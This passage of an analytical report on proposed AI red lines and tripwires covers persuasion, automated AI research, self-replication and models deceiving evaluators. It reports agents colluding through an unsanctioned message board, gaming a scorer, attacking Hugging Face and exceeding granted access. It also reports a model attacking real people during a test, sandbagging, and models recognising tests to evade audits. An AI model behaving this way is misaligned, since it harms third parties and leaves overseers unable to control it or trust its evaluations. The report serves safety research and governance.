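Most of the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

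None of these trials shows a tenfold gain over professional persuasion as a whole, but AI may already have reached Karnofsky's tripwire for one part of it. A 14-minute conversation with a debater paid £30 an hour costs £7, or 84 pence per point of opinion shifted. If an AI conversation costs 20 pence, which is a guess, each point costs about 1.5 pence, some 55 times less. If the campaign must also pay £2 to get each person to talk, the cost per point rises to £1.08 for the debater and 17 pence for the AI, which is then only about six times cheaper. AI could therefore dramatically improve persuasion for a campaign whose supporters already answer its text messages, but might not for one that has to find its audience.

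Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that work found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information do less to make people act. An evaluation that measures only changes in opinion could therefore rank models in the wrong order.

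### When a ban helps those who break it

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited political persuasion in their usage policies. Karnofsky worried that year that if models became very good at it, such bans would mainly help people willing to break them by getting past the safeguards or stealing the model weights.

Suppose two campaigns have $1 million each. One obeys the ban on using the model and persuades 10,000 people at $100 each. The other uses the model anyway and persuades 100,000 at $10 each. If both could use it, neither would gain an advantage, so the best safeguard may be to let everyone use the model, though that would be an unusual response to a tripwire.

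Karnofsky acknowledges that letting everyone use the model, though it protects against cheating, makes money more powerful. If one campaign has $5 million and the other $1 million, the richer one persuades 40,000 more people when persuading each person costs $100, but 400,000 more when it costs $10. He would therefore have a developer review a model that reached the tripwire before choosing a response. The review would cover how much the model amplifies persuasion, whether it relies on true information and whether it favours some points of view.

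The trials strengthen his case against relying on bans, because a few large companies cannot stop people from using a small open model that they have trained to persuade. But Hackenburg and colleagues identify a problem that equal access does not solve: the companies supplying the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### The Berkeley misinformation case

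Raman and colleagues set one threshold for fraud and another for misinformation. AI crosses the fraud threshold if it helps criminals extract sensitive information or clone identities more effectively than existing methods do. Whether it does depends on which existing method is used for comparison. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, for example, AI did no better than human experts but much better than ordinary phishing.

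The second threshold covers misinformation that causes immediate severe harm and could do more damage if it spread quickly. Raman and colleagues use "misinformation" to mean false information that isn't intended to deceive. Their example is false advice about vaccines during a pandemic, which harms the people who believe it and those they infect.

To apply this threshold, Raman and colleagues would first measure how reliable the model is. A model may invent facts, agree with a user who is wrong or leave a false assumption in a question uncorrected. The researchers suggest combining these faults into an uncertainty score for each output rather than setting a separate limit for each fault, partly because some invention may be unavoidable. The score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration can fail when people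 ask about topics unlike those in the tests.

They would then estimate the harm. Severity depends on where people use the model, and irreversible harm counts as more severe. For spread, they cite a six-level scale that runs from content in one community on one platform to content that triggers a policy response. They also consider how fast the content could spread.

The final limit depends on the area of use. Bad advice about house plants does less harm than bad medical advice, so healthcare needs a stricter limit. One common standard for medical products is 95% reliability with 95% confidence. A model could meet it by answering 59 independent test questions correctly in a row, because a model with exactly 95% reliability would do so less than 5% of the time:

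0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Raman and colleagues cite a reliability of 99.99% for emergency injectors. Demonstrating that reliability in a model would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row. They would forbid sensitive uses when both the uncertainty and the estimated risk are high.

Suppose a model gets 8% of its answers wrong. A novelist could use it safely, a gardening app might give advice that kills some plants, and a hospital would have to reject it under the 95% standard. A social network that posted its answers automatically could spread the errors to millions. The model is the same in each case, so the threshold is really on its use. Raman and colleagues largely agree, since they say misinformation may not justify stopping development. The developer can measure the error rate before release, but how the hospital or social network uses the model determines most of the harm. If the weights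 are public, the developer cannot enforce limits on use, though a health regulator still could.

Empirical evidence also casts doubt on whether one limit per model would work. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rankings of models by how manipulative they were did not carry over across tasks. A developer that tested only one kind of conversation could easily clear a model that was more manipulative in other kinds.

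Raman and colleagues seem unsure whether present harm has already passed their limit. In their introduction, they describe it as "(arguably) not yet at an intolerable level". In their case study, they report that many experts already consider the persuasive effects of advanced models unacceptable, and they ask whether thresholds for misinformation have come too late.

### How companies and the EU treat persuasion

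OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to Chen and colleagues, the testing had a serious weakness because OpenAI relied mainly on how persuasive people thought a message from its o1 model was, which rarely corresponds to how many people change their minds.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory matter, or as something its ordinary usage rules could cover. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was not even among the new research categories, which cover possible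 severe risks that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Under this approach, no level of persuasive ability triggers stronger safeguards, and the limits on campaigning have the weakness that Karnofsky described.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction, adding a critical level for harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also argues against very costly security for such models, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself.

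The evidence on such defences is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped when people read it before talking to a model. Revealing that the speaker is an AI may not be enough, since the chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment was about equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

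In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said that Google DeepMind had developed evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later described a study that measures participants' attitudes, randomly assigns participants to a version without AI or to explicit or non-explicit steering by a model, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. The study examines whether manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) recommends running such studies for specific contexts, which fits the finding that results from one task may not apply to another.

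Providers that follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They estimate the likelihood and severity of harmful manipulation, then must judge how much risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and repeat the process.

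### Whether persuasion belongs on the list

The best argument for leaving persuasion out of the red lines is that it rarely causes the sudden, irreversible harm that the Frontier Model Forum looks for, among other features. In the 2026 experiments, most of the effect on attitudes disappeared within a year. Even a very persuasive model needs people who are willing to talk to it, and few may want to discuss policy for 14 minutes without pay. The harm is also hard to measure, as Karnofsky admits.

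A limit on persuasive ability would also have drawbacks. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, and that conversations full of information could leave people better informed. Whether people end up better informed depends on whether the information is more accurate than what they would otherwise have heard, and much political advocacy is already misleading.

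But an effect that fades over several months can still decide an election held a week later, and the winner stays in office after voters' opinions have drifted back. People may also be poor at protecting themselves from false claims. In the same experiments, whether participants felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

These arguments favour a tripwire that leads to testing and review, rather than a flat prohibition. Nobody has identified a level of persuasive ability that is intolerable in itself, and a ban could give an advantage to whoever ignored it. But disregarding persuasive ability altogether is hard to defend now that AI has beaten every group of human experts in the largest direct comparison.

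Karnofsky also watches persuasion because rapid progress in ordinary persuasion could be an early sign that models might manipulate a company's own employees into bypassing its safeguards. The cost of finding an audience, which limits political persuasion, would hardly matter with employees, who already work with the model every day. The model might need to convince only one person with the right access. Experiments in which strangers discuss public policy reveal little about this danger.

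## Self-improvement, self-replication and loss of control

The proposals group three dangers: a system that copies itself, a system that speeds up AI research, and a system that acts against its operators' wishes, for example by talking an engineer into switching off its safeguards. The three need not occur together. A computer worm copies itself without doing research, an obedient research assistant could make AI progress ten times faster without copying itself, and an agent can defy its operators without doing either.

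| Proposal | Copying itself | Speeding up AI research | Acting against its operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Forbidden without explicit human approval and assistance | Self-improvement forbidden on the same terms, including building new systems of similar or greater ability | Undue gains in power forbidden by a separate line |
| Karnofsky | No tripwire | Doing the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically faster progress than in 2022–2024 | No tripwire, but a plan to prevent or detect it is among the safeguards |
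| Frontier Model Forum | Not mentioned | Rapid self-improvement, such as full automation of AI research | Using capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions |
| Raman and colleagues | Ability to replicate or to send out its own weights | Open-ended machine-learning work critical to improving models, or substantially faster research in AI, robotics or other sensitive fields | The stated concern, but without a threshold of its own |

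A laboratory could cross the Beijing line without reaching Karnofsky's tripwire, or the reverse, because the Beijing signatories wanted to keep people involved, while Karnofsky was worried about speed. An agent that retrains itself without asking and becomes slightly better at arithmetic has crossed the Beijing line but is nowhere near the tripwire. If people instead approve and help with every step, yet progress runs at five times its old pace, the laboratory has reached the tripwire without crossing the line.

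### Copying and escape

Replication means that a model starts a working copy of itself. Self-exfiltration means that it sends its weights out of the developer's network. Self-exfiltration is more serious because a developer can shut down copies on its own servers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes a system that escapes, acquires resources and keeps improving itself, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later. Testing such a system when it escapes would understate the harm.

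Tests since 2024 have generally suggested that models can copy themselves when the test environment gives them the necessary files and tools. That is much easier than escaping a guarded network and then paying for servers.

The Beijing wording covers "exact copies", so it could cover ordinary products in which an agent may start several instances of the same model to share a large task. The operator has usually approved this arrangement, but nobody approves each instance. A sensible reading would allow this and forbid copies that the operator has not authorised or cannot shut down. The Berkeley threshold has no exception for approved copying. Copying files and starting programs are routine for a model that can administer a server. A limit on the bare ability to self-replicate therefore probably no longer distinguishes one leading model from another, and that ability matters less than how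 well the developer guards the weights.

### Why automated research counts as a danger in itself

Research automation hurts nobody directly, unlike a cyberattack. The case for treating it as a danger rests on a chain of premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do most of the work of building better AI.
2. A company will be able to run far more of them than it could hire people.
3. More research labour will bring faster progress.
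4. Each gain will make the next one come sooner.
5. Progress at that speed will leave too little time to make the results safe.

Experts disagree about the first premise. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 workshop, describes a split between observers who expect full automation and others who see AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Researchers must choose which questions are worth a large experiment, and this skill is hard to test because the results of a choice may take months to appear. Karnofsky expects AI research to be automated before most other kinds because experiments give quick feedback, little of the work is physical and developers are training models for it.

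Karnofsky estimates that the top teams have at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that capable models could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. The size of the increase depends on the price of AI labour. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on 500 researchers. If AI does the same work at the same price, another $500 million only doubles the workforce. To get 500,000 AI researchers for that money, the company needs the price to fall a thousandfold. Karnofsky's tripwire is set at roughly equal cost, so it should give some warning before AI labour becomes that abundant, though perhaps not much if prices fall quickly.

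More labour may also run into other limits. If a fraction *f* of the time a project takes is work that AI can do *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

With *f* at 60% and *s* at 10, the project goes about 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 2.5 times faster, because the remaining 40% of the time is spent waiting for experiments to run. In a small real example, Google's AlphaEvolve system improved one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report.

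The premise that gains compound depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months and each further doubling needs *r* times as much work as the one before. Because research is also twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes *r* ÷ 2 times as long. If *r* is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 and so on, and progress explodes within four years. If *r* is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and it could change over time. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and say it may never happen.

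If it did happen, they expect that safety measures and governments would fall behind. When they wrote, the US and UK institutes tested models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally. Stolen systems would also be more dangerous, because a thief could use them to build better ones without a skilled workforce. Karnofsky adds that a lead of a few months could turn into a vast advantage, and that a race for scarce chips might end in violent conflict. He admits that the worst of these risks are "speculative and highly debatable".

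Automation would also speed up the parts of safety research and defence that are software. It would help less with passing laws or getting hospitals to install patches, which were already slow before AI. Clymer and colleagues accept that the spread of capable systems could strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating, but they favour caution until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

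They also describe a danger that doesn't require acceleration. When agents do most of a company's research, fewer people can notice if the agents falsify a safety experiment, slip bugs into code or plant harmful material in training data. Agents could also use computers meant for experiments to work on something nobody asked for. This argument needs only the first premise and the possibility that some agents have bad goals or that a rogue employee directs them. It is the more convincing of the two arguments because a company can lose track of its own research even at the current pace of progress.

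### The research tripwire in late 2026

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed figures on how far AI self-improvement has gone. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, contrasts Google's claims of self-improving AI with the company's own findings. It reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed a person to steer or contribute. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why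 training had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test of research skill.

The company also tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

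A large share of AI-written code evidently does not bring an equally large gain in speed. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. One complicated code migration went six times faster than a year earlier, but the overall pace of research changed much less, as one would expect if writing code was not the main constraint.

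Google's leaders have described AI self-improvement more enthusiastically than the company's safety report does. In the week of Argon's public release, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors and that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that such self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said people would continue to oversee the process because of concerns about losing control.

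These statements may not contradict the report. Its figures on code end in September, and Google released three more models in October and November. "Recursive self-improvement" can also mean anything from help with coding to a laboratory that runs without people. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu gave no measure of the effect. He also has commercial reasons to describe it as large. The report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, although it also relies on a survey of 12 senior staff. In his review of the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant.

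On this evidence, Google DeepMind had not reached Karnofsky's tripwire by the autumn. Its agents could not do all the work of its research teams, and a 30% rise that might be chance is not a dramatic acceleration. However, Karnofsky's baseline is 2022–2024, while the company used its own more recent trend. If that trend was already faster than in 2022–2024, the company's measurement would understate the acceleration, much as a marginal baseline can hide a growing risk.

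There is less evidence from other laboratories. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind suggested in September that all the leading laboratories were seeing the same early feedback loop. For an October report, the firm Gladstone AI questioned specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months, or sooner if governments did not slow it down. The forecast is worth taking seriously because they know their employers' unreleased systems, but it is still a forecast. Faster work would not meet Anthropic's revised threshold unless overall progress also sped up.

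The Berkeley limits are lower, and Google DeepMind seems to have crossed at least one of them. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports that in parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results by themselves. Agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and that share is due to grow. This looks like open-ended machine-learning work that contributes to better models. Raman and colleagues note that a model can reach this threshold without being able to keep improving indefinitely, for example because it lacks resources. Stopping there would leave a wide margin of safety before any intelligence explosion, but companies may not observe a limit set that early.

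### What counts as human approval

The Beijing line depends on people approving and assisting each improvement, but the signatories did not say what approval involves. Clymer and colleagues took up this problem after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They observe that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear, and recommend four safeguards instead of a definition:

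- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe.
- They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
- They should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
- They should have security strong enough to stop both AI systems and people from stealing critical software.

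The first two should be in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. The other two should be ready before AI can improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

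The layoff test is a clever measure of dependence because managers can at least imagine both losses. A company where AI writes three-quarters of the code might already meet it, even if progress has not accelerated. The higher threshold is vaguer, and Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for it. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so neither obliges a company to stop.

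If an engineer approves a thousand of an agent's code changes in an eight-hour day, each change gets about 29 seconds. This may satisfy the half of the Beijing wording that requires explicit human approval. But nobody can understand a thousand changes at that speed, and the agent could hide one that weakens a monitoring system, so the approval has almost no value under the first of the four safeguards.

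The engineer could do better by sorting the changes. If ten of them affect training, monitoring or safety tests, half an hour on each takes five hours and leaves about 11 seconds for each of the rest. A harmful change that looks routine could still get through. Clymer and colleagues therefore want oversight that works even when agents try to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. They would not let developers rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems, so the engineer could not simply have a second model read the thousand changes and accept its verdict.

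The word "assistance" makes the Beijing line stricter than it first appears. If a system may improve itself only with both human approval and assistance, a fully automated laboratory would cross the line even if a person signed off on every new model. At Google DeepMind, a person still checks every change before release, so approval is formally universal, while people contribute to about 88% of changes. The 88% figure is the more important one to track. The share of changes handed over entirely to agents would reach half in about three and a half years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in about 16 months if it kept growing by the same proportion.

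Approval is also limited because people can approve only what they see. An engineer might review every change that agents submit without knowing what else the agents are doing with the company's computers. The second safeguard is meant to address this, and OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows why a company needs it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the attack, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

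Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and began looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part because it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

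The red line on self-replication would not have covered this incident. METR does not report that the agents copied themselves, and they had little need to, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. The agents also did not speed up AI research or train a better model. Karnofsky's research tripwire and the Berkeley thresholds for autonomy therefore do not cover the incident, even though the Berkeley paper describes the whole category as "loss of human oversight".

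The Beijing line on power seeking fits better. The agents probably crossed it by gaining access that nobody had granted them, including administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems. The Forum's description of systems that use their capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions also fits better, but it is a category of risk with no threshold attached. A company could use it to identify such behaviour as a concern, but not to decide when to stop.

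Whether OpenAI lost control depends on what control means. The company could still end the agents' runs, and activity fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July, though METR does not know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had the power to stop the agents but for a long time did not use it effectively, presumably because it did not know enough about what they were doing. Clymer and colleagues' second safeguard is meant to prevent this failure. They also recommend a plan for restricting agents as soon as they behave suspiciously, and for shutting them down if necessary.

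One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. It is less alarming in some respects, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and an impossible task gives an agent an unusual incentive to cheat. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in METR's findings suggests a wider plan. However, developers will keep setting impossible tasks by accident, and the behavior was not limited to a few instances. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in.

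The case also shows how much work it takes to assess a breach. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to cover both questions, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without those answers, a regulator could establish that a system had crossed a red line but not whether the developer's fixes would prevent the next system from doing so.

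The incident is a good reason to add the tripwire for planning, coordination and evasion of oversight that Karnofsky left off his main list. METR judged that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a long time. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time could therefore find each of them below a threshold that the group exceeds.

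## Deceiving evaluators

A model that misleads its evaluators could make them underestimate its dangerous capabilities in every area at once. Developers usually decide to release a model partly because it failed certain tests, such as the easier tests in Karnofsky's scheme. If the model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer learns nothing from the result and has reason to doubt the model's failures at hacking and AI research too. Successes remain informative unless the model cheated, because a model can't break into a well-defended network without the ability to do so. The developer could therefore still discover that a deceptive model had crossed a capability threshold, but could not verify that it hadn't.

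Raman and colleagues treat the deception of evaluators as a risk that affects the others, including loss of control. In their example, a model hides its knowledge of weapons during testing, the company releases it widely, and a terrorist uses the model to cause a pandemic.

### The Beijing and Berkeley lines

The Beijing signatories would forbid any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four red lines. In the Berkeley report, a model poses an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety properties.

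The Berkeley red line is broader than the Beijing one. A model that hid its bias against older women from a bank's auditors would cross only the Berkeley line, because the Beijing signatories did not list discrimination as a danger.

In another respect the Beijing line is broader, because it requires only that the system cause a misunderstanding. The Berkeley line, from Raman and colleagues, starts from a definition by Park and colleagues, in which deception means systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than the truth. Suppose a model writes poor code whenever a task looks like an exam, because it learned from many careless exam answers. Its developer would keep underrating its hacking skills. The model has arguably crossed the Beijing line, but probably not the Berkeley one, since the poor code serves no end. The Beijing line is easier to apply because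 nobody has to establish why the model did it, but evaluators who use bad tests could blame the model for their own mistake.

A breach of either line is hard to observe, because evaluators notice deception only when it fails or when they have set it up themselves. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra found some examples of sandbagging, though OpenAI said this did not mean that the model routinely deceived users. Occasional examples do not amount to persistent deception, but a model that deceived its evaluators persistently and well would leave them no examples to find. This makes it very hard for developers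 to meet the burden of proof that IDAIS places on them.

### The 60% rule

Raman and colleagues do not think methods for detecting deception directly are mature enough for high-stakes decisions. They instead propose measuring how well a model can distinguish tests from real use, because it would need this ability to hide something only from its testers.

Under their provisional rule, a model poses an intolerable risk of deceiving evaluators if it correctly tells testing from real use at least 60% of the time, "barring strong evidence of alignment". Alignment here means reliably pursuing the goals its developers intend. A model that only guessed would be right about half the time. They argue that a model at 60% has a "non-negligible" ability to mislead, and that many other test results may no longer be trustworthy. They want developers to check often during training and stop scaling the model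 up if it reaches the limit. This is stricter than most company rules, which mainly govern release.

Frequent checks require long tests. A model that guesses on 100 questions gets 60 or more right about 3% of the time. If its developer repeats the test at 20 points during training, the chance of at least one false breach is about 44%. With 1,000 questions each time, that chance is practically zero.

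Raman and colleagues raise a more serious objection themselves. A model could recognise tests but deliberately answer at random when asked about them, and so score 50% throughout training, however sophisticated it became. A high score is therefore a warning, but a low score does not show that a model is unable to recognise tests, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve. For this reason they have low confidence in the 60% figure and advise regulators to rely mainly on the general line.

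Researchers may be able to get around the objection by examining a model's internal workings instead of asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment in at least some layers of the network. Such a signal does not depend on honest answers, but it does not show what the model does with the information.

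### Why false alarms matter

Suppose evaluators show a model an equal mix of tests and real conversations. Its score depends on how often it says "test" in each:

share correct = (share of tests it calls tests + share of real cases it calls real) ÷ 2

| Says "test" in tests | Says "test" in real cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 90% | 53% |
| 96% | 76% | 60% |
| 96% | 20% | 88% |

The model in the top row labels nearly everything a test, so its accuracy is barely above chance. The model in the bottom row recognises the same share of tests but makes few mistakes, which puts it far over the limit. With an equal mix of tests and real use, a model reaches 60% accuracy when it answers "test" at least 20 percentage points more often in tests than in real use. Accuracy also depends on the mix. If nine in ten of the examples were tests, a model that always answered "test" would score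 90% without distinguishing tests from real use at all.

### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated the method and applied it to 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the transcript's main purpose was to complete a task or to measure performance, and averaged the answers into a score.

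Both teams report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and colleagues found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. Li and colleagues found values from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

These figures are not percentages of correct answers, so nobody can compare them with the 60% limit directly. But they do imply a minimum. If a model could not reach 60% on an equal mix wherever researchers drew the line between "test" and "real", its AUROC could be at most

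0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.68

All 12 models are above that. By the same reasoning, with the best dividing line, the weakest model would be right at least 65% of the time and the strongest at least 76%.

A model deciding for itself whether it is being tested may choose a worse cutoff between tests and real use. In one part of the study, six models gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5, meaning they suspected a test roughly half the time. In another, three leading models gave a group of benchmarks an average score above 0.83. A model with both averages would be right about two-thirds of the time, though the two parts asked different questions. The results also depend on choices that have little to do with test awareness. For example, every model rated real transcripts as more realistic when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the AI's side.

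Whether a model exceeds the Berkeley limit can depend on the kind of test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real coding sessions by AISI staff and reran similar tasks in a simulation. They showed models one transcript of each kind and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Souly and colleagues call this near chance, but it is over the Berkeley limit if the limit is read literally. However, choosing between two transcripts is easier than judging one alone. Under a standard statistical model, 62% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 59% on single transcripts, which is just under the limit.

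When the simulated task gave the same models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they recognised the tests with high accuracy and often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive. This may be unavoidable, because the situations evaluators most need to test rarely occur in practice.

### What the 96% figure shows

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

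This is a strong reason not to assume that the model took the scenarios at face value. It does not show that the model exceeds the 60% limit, because the report gives no rate for real use. If considering that it might be in a test counted as answering "test", Mythos 5.2 would be under the limit only if it also considered this in more than 76% of real cases. That would be surprising for everyday requests, but less so for real situations as sensitive as those in an alignment test.

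A model can also consider that it is being tested without believing it. Souly and colleagues observed that models often mention a test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. In their study, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned tests in 17% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it was slightly better at recognising tests when asked, so ranking the two models by mentions would have put them in the wrong order on that ability.

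To apply the Berkeley rule, evaluators need to take the same measurement in tests and in real use. Reflection AI did this for its Beam model and found that, in safety evaluations other than jailbreak tests, Beam mentioned being in a test about as often as in ordinary traffic. The company cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic also used a measure based on Mythos 5.2's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. This measure is more relevant than the 96% figure, but Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

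False alarms can be dangerous in themselves. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026) and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would come to harm. The Berkeley rule would have counted "test" as the correct answer in the July incident, because the model was being tested, even though the potential victims were real.

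### Whether the limit was too low

Leading models had probably passed the 60% threshold by the time Needham and colleagues published, a few months after the Berkeley report. Developers have since built more capable models. They broke no promise by doing so, because the threshold isn't binding, and Raman and colleagues had called the figure preliminary.

A 60% threshold does look too low to be a reason to stop training. A competent reader can usually tell an exam question from a request to fix a broken spreadsheet, and a model that couldn't would not be very useful. A higher threshold would probably only postpone the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) found that models get steadily better at recognizing evaluations as they get larger, so larger models would eventually pass any fixed threshold below 100%.

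The concern behind the rule has proved sounder than the number it sets. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that can tell when it is being tested could appear harmless until its release, and wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Developers have measured and disclosed the problem, but they have not treated it as a red line.

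They could appeal to the exception for strong evidence of alignment, which Raman and colleagues do not define. But much of this evidence comes from tests. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that if models often notice audits and can strategically hide bad goals, the audits would probably miss even a coherently misaligned model. Anthropic also relies on its experience with earlier models and training methods. That evidence is less circular, but it may not apply to a much more capable successor.

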